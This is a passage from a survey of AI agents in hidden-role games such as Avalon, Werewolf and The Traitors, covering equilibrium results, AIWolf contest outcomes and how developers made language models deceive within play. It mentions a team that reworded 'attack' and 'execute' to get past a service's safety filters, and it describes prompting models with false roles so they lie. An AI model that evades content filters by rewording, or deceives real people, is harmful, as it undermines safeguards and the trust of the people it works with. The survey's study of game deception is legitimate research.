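Real games have no such mediator, but the players can replace it with secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for calculating a joint result without revealing anyone's private information. The players also divide the mediator's memory into pieces, so that any majority can reconstruct it while a minority learns nothing. The method works if fewer than half of the players are disloyal, and the players can make the chance of error as small as they like.

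The players also need private channels, where others can see that two players are exchanging messages but can't read them. Carminati and colleagues use a simple game to show how valuable these channels can be. One player is secretly disloyal, and everybody chooses 0 or 1 at once. The loyal players win only if all the choices match, including the disloyal player's. With five players, they can win 1/16 of the time without communication. Public messages don't improve this, because the disloyal player hears them too.

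With private messages, the loyal side can win 1/6 of the time. The mediator picks at random from the 12 sequences of five digits in which at most one digit differs from the rest, and tells each player only their own digit. For a disloyal player who is told 0, six sequences are equally likely. In four of them, the other players already disagree, so the loyal side has lost. In the remaining two, the others all have 0 or all have 1. The disloyal player can't tell which, so either choice lets the loyal side win in one case out of six.

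### An election with three cards

Small changes to the cards can also matter a great deal. In another example from Carminati and colleagues, two of three players receive loyal cards and the third receives a disloyal card. They talk, then vote simultaneously to elect one of themselves. The winner's side wins the game, and the disloyal player also wins if nobody gets a majority.

If the loyal cards are identical, the disloyal player can say whatever a loyal player would say. The loyal players then learn nothing from the discussion and can do no better than elect someone at random, which gives them a 2/3 chance of winning.

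Now suppose one loyal card is marked "A" and the other "B", and everyone announces their letter. If the disloyal player says "A", two players claim "A" and only one claims "B", so the player who said "B" must be loyal. Likewise, if the disloyal player says "B", the player who said "A" must be loyal. Anyone who says something else is disloyal. The two loyal players always know whom to elect, and their two votes are a majority, so they win every time.

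The letters give the loyal players linked private information, even though they seem unrelated to the election. Each loyal player knows which card the other must have, and the disloyal player can't claim either card without duplicating a true claim. The ordinary loyal cards in a typical Avalon deck also differ, but players follow a strong convention of not using the differences, so Carminati and colleagues treated the cards as identical.

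### The exact values

Even with a mediator, Avalon was too large to solve directly, so Carminati and colleagues first removed choices that don't affect the game's value. For example, the resistance has a majority, so the mediator can dictate each team. With five players, the spies do best by letting both two-person missions succeed, after which the resistance needs to win only one of the three remaining missions. Simplifications like these reduced the game from about 10^56 situations to roughly 10^8 or fewer. A fast variant of CFR then came close to equilibrium in under ten minutes for the largest version, although calculating the exact fractions took much longer.

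The table shows how often the resistance wins under best play. Mordred is a spy whom Merlin can't see, and Percival can't tell Merlin from the spy Morgana.

| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3/10 (30.0%) | 1/3 (33.3%) |
| Merlin | 2/3 (66.7%) | 3/4 (75.0%) |
| Merlin and Mordred | 731/1782 (41.0%) | 6543/12464 (52.5%) |
| Merlin and two Mordreds | 5/18 (27.8%) | 99/340 (29.1%) |
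| Merlin, Mordred, Percival and Morgana | 67/120 (55.8%) | Too large to solve |

The first two rows match Christiano's results. Christiano also assumed that the two smallest missions could always be left out. Carminati and colleagues found that leaving them out slightly changes the value of the six-player versions with Mordred, because each team the mediator names can reveal something about Merlin. Christiano's follow-up post, *Simplifying avalon* (2018), had described a simplification for six players that Carminati and colleagues later proved correct.

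Hiding one spy from Merlin lowers the five-player value from 66.7% to 41.0%. The resistance then completes three missions 67% of the time, instead of always. When it does, the Assassin finds Merlin 39% of the time, up from 33%, because the mediator has to use Merlin's partial knowledge in ways that give the Assassin clues.

With two Mordreds, Merlin knows nothing about who the spies are, but the resistance still wins 27.8% of the time. That is more than the 20% obtained by multiplying 3/10, its chance of winning without special roles, by 2/3, the chance that the Assassin guesses wrong. As in the election, the resistance benefits from having one loyal player whose card differs from the others, even though the card gives that player no information about the spies.

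In the best strategy for the spies, neither claims to be Merlin. The mediator therefore knows that the one player who does, call them A, is loyal. It picks another player, B, and sends A and B with each of the other three players in turn. Only six possible trios contain A, so three attempts find the loyal trio half the time. If the first attempt succeeds, the Assassin has three candidates for Merlin. If a later one succeeds, the Assassin knows that Merlin is A or B, the two players who were on every team. The resistance therefore wins

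1/6 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 5/18

of its games.

### Comparison with DeepRole's silent games

The resistance won 34.4% of the games in which copies of DeepRole filled all five seats. Serrino and colleagues included Merlin and the Assassin in these games, so the corresponding exact value is 2/3. The gap of 32 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, since the standard error over 1,500 games is about 1.2 points.

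The gap suggests that communication greatly helps a resistance that has Merlin. Private messages let him share everything he knows without helping the Assassin. DeepRole's Merlin could share his knowledge only through proposals and votes, which the Assassin also saw.

But the two figures are not strictly comparable. The 2/3 is the win rate the resistance can guarantee against perfect spies, while the 34.4% is how often one program won as the resistance against copies of itself. A better silent resistance might win more often, and better spies might reduce its win rate. The rules also differ slightly. In the version Carminati and colleagues solved, the fifth proposal of a round goes ahead without a vote. In DeepRole's version, players can reject it, and the resistance then loses the game.

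A fairer comparison would use the exact value of Avalon without communication, which Carminati and colleagues did not calculate. That value must lie between 20% and 66.7%. If a silent resistance always trusts players 1 and 2, and Merlin votes as if he knew nothing, it completes three missions at least 3/10 of the time. The Assassin then has to guess blindly who Merlin is, so the resistance wins at least 3/10 × 2/3 = 20% of its games. It can't guarantee more than the 2/3 it can guarantee with private channels, because players who have those channels can choose not to use them. Private communication therefore raises the resistance's guaranteed win rate by at most about 47 percentage points.

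DeepRole's resistance had a win rate well above the 20% minimum. Merlin's votes probably passed on some useful information, although mistakes by the spies would also have raised the win rate.

### Best play does not sound like conversation

Carminati and colleagues say that the best communication in hidden-role games probably looks more like a cryptographic protocol than natural language. According to the mediator argument, a persuasive speech proves nothing, because a perfect spy can make any speech that a loyal player could make. Encryption lets Merlin's allies use his information without having to judge who sounds honest, and without the spies finding out who supplied it.

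The strategies may also be impossible for people to follow. Carminati and colleagues suspect this because values such as 731/1782 are awkward fractions. Of their new solutions, the one for the version with two Mordreds was the easiest to explain. They describe the others as highly mixed, meaning that players must choose among many moves with particular probabilities.

The exact values are therefore a poor guide to how well people could do by talking. People usually talk in public and can't run encryption in their heads. Carminati and colleagues proved that finding the value with only public communication is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no method that stays fast as games get larger. They don't know whether any method always finishes. On ProAvalon.com, people who could use a public chat won 40.3% of their games as the resistance, much closer to DeepRole's 34.4% than to 2/3. This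 only roughly indicates how much conversation helps, because the human spies made mistakes too.

Mistakes matter more in games between people than the exact values suggest. A spy who hesitates or contradicts an earlier claim gives the resistance information that a perfect spy would not, and a persuasive spy can benefit when loyal players judge others by how they sound. An agent that talks well might therefore beat human players without playing close to an equilibrium. A program that played the equilibrium would need teammates who knew its protocol, and most people would find its messages meaningless.

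Some useful protocols are simple enough for people to follow. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) proposes one for *The Traitors*, a television game in which a few Traitors hide among a larger group, the Faithful. Each player votes for the next surviving player in an agreed order, such as alphabetically by first name, so everybody receives one vote and a random tie-break decides who leaves. This has the same effect as blind voting, but everyone can immediately see who deviates, and they vote that player out the next day. Near the end, when punishment would come too late, the Faithful switch to voting at random.

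Knight compared the protocol with a game in which the Faithful always vote at random and the Traitors all vote for the same victim. With the player numbers used on television, the protocol makes the Faithful about four times as likely to win against three Traitors, and 62 to 84 times as likely against four. It requires no encryption and almost no discussion, since the players only have to agree on the order and check that everyone follows it.

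## Language models enter the same games, 2019 to 2026

Most human players would not understand the best protocols that Carminati and colleagues found. AIWolf's natural language division, by contrast, requires programs to play Werewolf in ordinary Japanese or English. It was running by 2018, years before ChatGPT, so programs with and without large language models have competed in it, and in 2023 and 2025 they played in the same games.

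### Phrase books, 2019

Five teams entered the 2019 contest, and *Overview of AIWolfDial 2019 Shared Task* (Kano, Aranha and colleagues, 2019) describes how their agents worked. CanisLupus searched for keywords. If a sentence contained "divined", a player's name and "werewolf", the agent treated it as the coded statement that the speaker had checked that player and found a werewolf. It then chose its next move by standard tactics and picked a prepared sentence to express it. Udon, which shares its name with the protocol champion of 2015 and 2016, also translated what it read into the coded language first, so both agents were essentially protocol programs with stock phrases added.

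The phrase book let agents say a few things that the ten statements of 2015 had not. An agent called forestsan tried to survive by avoiding attention, so it kept asking other players questions and answered theirs with lines such as "I won't tell you". Another agent, Dreaming, scored every player on credibility, and as a werewolf it gave higher scores to players who might be the possessed. It could also thank its supporters.

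Judges scored the game logs from 1 to 5 for how natural and consistent the talk was, and the organisers published no win rates. Udon came first in Japanese with an average of 4.0. In the games where Google's translation service connected the Japanese agents to an English one, Udon scored 3.1, while CanisLupus rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Because the scores changed this much with translation, they are weak evidence of which agents played well.

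### A rule-based agent among language models, 2023

By 2023 most entrants used ChatGPT, so the organisers raised the time limit for a reply from five seconds to five minutes. Of the six agents in the Japanese games, five used language models and one, called am, used rules. Its developers had started from the 2018 runner-up and added phrases they had seen in games between people, including an "ummm" for when it had nothing to say.

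Kano and colleagues report that the agent am scored best of the six for matching its votes and other actions to the conversation (3.8 out of 5) and worst for varied expression (2.1). It came fifth overall. The organisers suggest that carefully tuned rules chose actions better than a language model following a written prompt.

That may be true, but the judges' scores are poor evidence for it. sUper IL, which had the second-best score for matching actions to talk, chose all its votes and targets at random. It also came first overall, so its fluent talk may have made its random votes look reasonable.

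One game from that year shows why win rates would not have settled the matter either. The agent am was the werewolf. After the first day, the real seer and the possessed were both out of the game, leaving am with two villagers, kanolab and ChatWolf. Then am announced that it was a werewolf. The organisers interpret this as an attempt at a power play, in which the werewolf and the possessed vote together, but the possessed was already out.

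The agent am, playing a werewolf, confessed and added, "I want to eat delicious humans!" The kanolab agent, which ran on GPT-4, noticed the confession and asked for votes against am. ChatWolf, which used a much smaller model, made remarks that the organisers could not interpret and voted with am, so am won the game. The organisers did not use win rates in 2023, partly because an agent could win without any meaningful conversation.

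### Telling the model a false role

Developers soon found it harder to make a language model lie than talk. The team behind MIV, an English-speaking entrant in 2023, told ChatGPT that the possessed was a compulsive liar. In the team's experience, language models "are either too obvious or do not achieve deception at all".

The kanolab team worried that the model would announce its role, so they told it that it was the seer when it was the possessed, and a villager when it was the werewolf. In another part of the prompt, they still asked it to help the werewolves win.

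An agent called Mille used the same trick in a Japanese contest in the winter of 2024 (Kano, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025, *人狼知能コンテスト 2024冬季国内大会自然言語部門の概要*). It ran on a small language model, with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The model was given a false role, and Mille reported the seer's results in fixed lines, whether those results were real or invented. Mille won 79 of its 154 games (51.3%) and finished third of seven. Both agents above it used larger models from OpenAI, but so did three of the four below it.

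Mille won 18 of its 32 games as the possessed, the best rate of any agent in that role. It won 12 of 30 (40%) as the werewolf, compared with 46% for werewolves in general. With about 30 games per role, both results are close to what chance could produce.

Such an agent still deceives in the sense used for these games, but the deception comes from the code around the model. When the agent is a werewolf, the code prompts the model as if it were a villager, so the model writes like one. Avalocution, which let DeepRole talk, similarly hid its secrets by leaving them out when it chose a sentence.

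Withholding the agent's real role from the part of the program that talks probably works best in small games. A lone werewolf loses little this way, but in a game with three werewolves, the agent might accuse its own partners.

The organisers concluded from the winter games that language models could not lie deliberately within a single session. They had seen agents reveal their role after another player asked several times, and adopt a claim after hearing it often enough. This shows that the models were easily swayed, but not that they couldn't lie at all. In their report on the next international contest, the organisers called it an open question how far language models can maintain the two conflicting pictures of a player that lying requires.

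### The 2025 match

That contest included the fullest match so far between an old AIWolf program and language models. In *AIWolfDial 2025*, Kano, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) report on eight agents that played five-player games in English. All of them used language models except mille, which was developed by Katsuki Ohto, who also developed the winter agent. For mille, Ohto reused a program from the 2017 protocol division, which drew on another team's entry, and made it translate between the coded language and English.

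To speak, mille turned a coded statement into an English sentence. It interpreted each sentence it received by finding the closest match among sentences with known codes and using that match's code. If nothing was close enough, it treated the sentence as "skip", the code for having nothing to say. A single comparison could take more than ten seconds, so mille switched to a cruder method when time ran short.

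The win counts in the table are calculated from the published win rates in each role. The last column averages the human judges' rankings, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), on five criteria.

| Agent | Language model | Games won | Win rate | Judges' average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CanisLupus | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 of 73 | 67% | 2.7 |
| kanolab-nw | GPT-4o | 47 of 75 | 63% | 2.8 |
| sunamelli | GPT-4.1 | 45 of 75 | 60% | 2.2 |
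| CamelliaDragons | GPT-4o | 40 of 75 | 53% | 3.0 |
| GPTaku | ChatGPT, for speech only | 36 of 77 | 47% | 2.8 |
| yharada | GPT-4o | 34 of 74 | 46% | 2.5 |
| mille | None | 34 of 77 | 44% | 4.3 |
| Character-Lab | GPT-5 mini | 26 of 74 | 35% | 3.4 |

The organisers also published an average that counts the villager role twice, because each game has two villagers. It puts mille fifth with 47.7%. But mille won 37.5% of its games as the possessed, 33.3% as the seer, 60.0% as a villager and 31.3% as the werewolf, so that average should be

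(37.5 + 33.3 + 2 × 60.0 + 31.3) / 5 ≈ 44.4%,

which again puts it seventh.

### How far behind was mille?

The eight agents played 120 games between them, and the village won 71, or 59%. That is above the 47% a village would win by blind voting, although the village also had a seer to help it.

mille won 34 of its 77 games, while an average entrant playing the same mix of roles would have won about 40. Chance typically shifts such a total by a little over four wins, so mille may have been no worse than average. It was very probably weaker than CanisLupus, which won about 11 more games than expected for its roles. The organisers also warn that the win rates are unreliable because they had no time to run every combination of teams and roles.

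The results by role suggest that mille struggled as the seer. It won only 5 of 15 games in that role, the lowest rate of the eight, whereas as a villager it won 18 of 30, the same rate as the field. A villager can help by voting sensibly, but the seer has to convince the others that its report is true and a rival's is false. A stock sentence may not be enough to do that against a model that can argue. Fifteen games are too few to be sure of this.

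mille also misunderstood much of what it heard. It read many sentences as role claims or seers' reports when they were neither, and Ohto's team reported that its role estimates and votes worked less well than they had hoped. Protocol programs depend heavily on counting claimants, so this kind of mistake does a lot of damage. Suppose a villager asks why agent 2 chose to check agent 4. If mille takes the question for a seer's report, it sees one more seer than there is, and every calculation that follows starts from the wrong list of liars.

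The match therefore tested mille's strategy and its English together. A fairer test of the strategy would have given mille a language model as an interpreter, or made the language models play in the coded language.

GPTaku comes closest to the first of these. Takuma Okada and Takeshi Ito gave it hand-written rules for every role and used ChatGPT only to put its decisions into words. Its villagers sometimes falsely claimed to be the seer, the tactic that Ito and Grimbergen had tried in Udon years earlier. Good English led the judges to rank its talk far above mille's, but GPTaku won 36 of 77 games, only two more than mille. The two programs followed different rules, though, and the organisers attribute GPTaku's low win rate largely to how rigid its rules were.

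### What the judges saw

Four people ranked the agents' talk in ten games and put mille last on all five criteria. The organisers also had two language models rank the agents. GPT-5's rankings agreed with the human judges' except on consistency, where GPTaku ranked below mille. This may be because mille says little and chooses from a fixed stock of phrases, which gives it few chances to contradict itself.

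The judges' rankings of the agents' talk did not closely match their win rates. The judges ranked yharada second, but it won only 46% of its games. CanisLupus won the most games and ranked third with them. Character-Lab won the fewest, even though it had a module that tracked probabilities for every player's role, as the better protocol programs did, and wrote its sentences with GPT-5 mini, the newest model in the match.

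The 2025 contest also introduced games with 13 players, including three werewolves who could talk in private. Teams entered several copies of the same agent to fill the seats. The human judges ranked CamelliaDragons, which ran on GPT-4o, below both copies of mille on every criterion. The organisers found that many agents ignored questions and role claims or repeated themselves. One agent commented on how quiet everyone was before anyone had had a turn to speak that day. The werewolves showed little of the teamwork that the private channel was meant to encourage.

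Only 13 of these games took place. One copy of mille won two and the other won six, which shows that win rates over so few games are unreliable.

In the 2025 match, a program from 2017 with poor English kept up with some agents built on the models of 2024 and 2025. All the models in these contests are old by now, so the result provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. The call for the 2026 contest (AIWolfDial, 2026) scheduled two rounds for July and August, with villages of five and nine players. It also added a track in which agents can speak whenever they like, up to four times a day, instead of waiting for a turn.

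### Avalon and the return of older methods

From 2023, researchers could compare language models with earlier agents in Avalon using a shared test, AvalonBench, by Light and colleagues. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), it supplies ready-made agents for each role and baseline opponents that stay the same across studies.

More recent work also measures language models against each other. In *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), the opponent in every Avalon game is OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The paper's own agent collects reusable tactics from its games in a "skill bank". Its win rate was within about 1% of the win rates of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Such results rank the language models but can't show how any of them would do against DeepRole.

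Researchers have also kept building agents without language models. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) trains small neural networks on a five-player version of Avalon and on Rescue the General, the game in which Aitchison and colleagues had rewarded agents for misleading others.

Other researchers combine the two approaches. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, from 2025, returns to CFR, the method behind DeepRole's planner. CFR needs a list of possible actions, and nobody can list every sentence a player might say, so the paper groups sentences that serve the same purpose in the game. CFR then chooses among the groups, much as an AIWolf program chose among coded statements, and a language model supplies the words. The groups come from what language models say, whereas AIWolf's list depended on what a committee thought players would need.

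This approach has the same weakness as early poker programs that treated similar bets as identical. Two accusations may fall into the same group even if one is far more convincing, and CFR then can't learn to prefer it.

*CSP4SDG* (2025) leaves the reasoning about roles to a constraint solver, a program that searches for assignments that fit a set of conditions. Udon similarly ruled out impossible sets of werewolves. The paper tests the solver on records of Avalon games, some with dialogue and some with only votes and mission results. In the games without dialogue, the solver's accuracy was 0.33 to 0.36 from an objective point of view, 0.67 from Merlin's, and 0.73 from that of an evil minion, who starts with far more information.

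A language model given the solver's conclusions in those games did exactly as well as the solver alone. In games with dialogue, the model did worse even with accurate hints from the solver, apparently because the conversation outweighed them. According to the paper, language models are good at extracting information from talk but not at the combinatorial reasoning that should follow. This finding is about the models of 2025 and may not hold for later ones.

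### Where the strategy comes from

DeepRole calculated its strategy, and the early AIWolf programs took theirs from rules or game logs. A language model starts with what it learned from its training text about Werewolf, lying and argument, but developers in the contests also added a good deal of strategy through prompts. In 2023 one team instructed its agent, when playing the werewolf or the possessed, to claim to be the seer if nobody else had. Another told its agent how to vote when two players claimed to be the seer. Programmers used to write these same rules in code. Now they write them in English, and the model may ignore them.

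In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested whether small language models could learn strategy by playing. The team used reinforcement fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further by rewarding some of its outputs. The model in training played one seat in each of six hidden-role games, and language models that were not being trained played the other seats. It received a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost.

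This worked poorly. The clearest success was in Secret Hitler, where the average reward ended at about 0.63. In Avalon it rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and in Werewolf it reached 0.88 before falling back to 0.38. As in Rescue the General, a reward based only on the result gave little guidance about which actions mattered, and other players' mistakes may have decided the game anyway.

Zhang and colleagues then rewarded the models for something narrower. A model read the record of an unfinished game and named each player's side in Avalon, or the werewolves in Werewolf. Its accuracy improved during training in both games:

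| Model | Avalon, early | Avalon, late | Werewolf, early | Werewolf, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% | 78% | 46% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65% | 71% | 47% | 65% |
| Qwen3-4B | 62% | 70% | 33% | 44% |
| GLM-4-9B | 58% | 69% | 29% | 50% |

In a five-player game of Avalon, calling every player loyal would score 60%, so some of the early gain could come from learning how many spies there are. Results from different points in a game are more convincing. One model's score for finding werewolves rose from 0.42 to 0.53 when it judged after the first day, but from 0.34 to 0.75 when it judged after the third. A model that had only learned the usual number of werewolves, or the right format for its answers, would not have gained so much more from the later evidence. Training in role prediction had already helped the crewmates in Hidden Agenda.

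Zhang and colleagues could also train models to influence votes, but only when the reward measured that influence directly, and the gains depended more on the set-up. Learning to identify other players' roles seems easier than learning to influence them, perhaps because a player's role is fixed, whereas the effect of a speech depends on who is listening.

### What an agent can say

A language model can give reasons, which the ten coded statements of 2015 did not allow, and it can also put pressure on other players. When kanolab-nw targets a player for elimination in the 2025 games, it produces remarks meant to create unease about that player, such as that it is suspicious how little they doubt anyone. No coded statement could express such a remark, because it contains no finding and no checkable claim.

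Models did not use this freedom well at first. In 2023 several teams found that ChatGPT tended to make safe remarks, such as urging everyone to share information and discuss the matter carefully. One team told its agent to voice suspicion even without good grounds, to get other players to reveal more. Another used rules to generate its agent's first sentence of each game day. In 2025 the sunamelli team had to replace "attack" with "bite" and "execute" with "vote out" to get past the safety filters on the service it used.

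Free language also weakens the link between an agent's accuracy and its influence. In *A Comparative Analysis of Protocols and Natural Language for Tactical Communication in Werewolf AI*, Mikami and Yamato (2026) took statements about roles and attempts to steer votes from game logs and checked how often each succeeded. Some agents guessed roles accurately but persuaded nobody, while others guessed wrongly and still led the village's vote. Mikami and Yamato attribute the difference to rhetoric. In the coded language, every accusation of a given kind looked the same, so an agent could gain influence only through its record and its timing.

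How much talking helps the majority depends on whether players speak all at once or in turn. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes experiments by Huang and Xiao (2026) in which language-model agents played Mafia. In all nine line-ups tested with 8 to 46 players, agents that all spoke at once were better at finding the hidden adversaries than agents that could not speak. When the agents spoke in turn, most of this advantage disappeared. With 70 players, agents that read eight statements a day did worse than silent ones.

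The experiments don't show why turns have this effect, but the AIWolf logs contain evidence of a possible cause. The organisers of the 2025 contest saw agents agree one after another with whatever somebody had just said. Agents that speak at the same moment can't do this, so each adds an independent opinion. Braverman and colleagues' blind-voting scheme also relies on simultaneous announcements.

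### Reading what an agent believes

A language model has no readable list of probabilities like DeepRole's list of 60. A researcher can ask it who the spies are, as Zhang and colleagues do, and compare its answers before and after somebody speaks. But the answer is generated text, and it may not match whatever determines the model's vote.

The contests give reason to doubt that it does. In the 2023 game that am won, the organisers found that the agents' votes and attacks did not match what they had said. One agent was designed to vote at random, but the others also seemed to disregard the role claims. In an extract from the winter 2024 games, two agents kept calling for votes against a player who had already left, while a third pointed out that the player was gone.

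This makes deception harder to measure than it was with the older programs. Researchers can still find many of a language model's lies, but someone has to interpret each sentence, and it is hard to establish how a lie affected the listener.

Hybrid agents partly restore the ability to trace an agent's reasoning. In *CSP4SDG*, the solver works from stated conditions, so a researcher can trace why it suspects a player. In CamelliaDragons and CanisLupus, the model writes a plan or a running memo that shapes what it says later. A memo is easier to follow than 60 probabilities, but no formula links it to the next move.

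### From one game to another

DeepRole's 45 networks work only for five-player Avalon with one set of roles. Moving to six players would require retraining all of them. The protocol programs were tied to the coded language, and mille shows how much worse such a program can perform when only the language changes.

Language models are far more flexible. Zhang and colleagues used the same kinds of model in Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler and three other games. *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* uses one method for both Avalon and Diplomacy, a game of negotiation between seven European powers. In 2025, six of the eight AIWolf teams entered the new 13-player games as well as the five-player ones.

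The 13-player games showed that a model can take part in a new game without playing it well. It is also unclear how far skill learned in one game helps in another. In their first experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on each game and tested it on the same game. The results show that one training method suits several games, but they don't show that a model trained on Avalon becomes better at Werewolf.

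Experience does not always help even within one game. Huang and Xiao let groups of agents pass strategy notes from one generation to the next. After sixty generations, groups with notes scored lower than groups without them.
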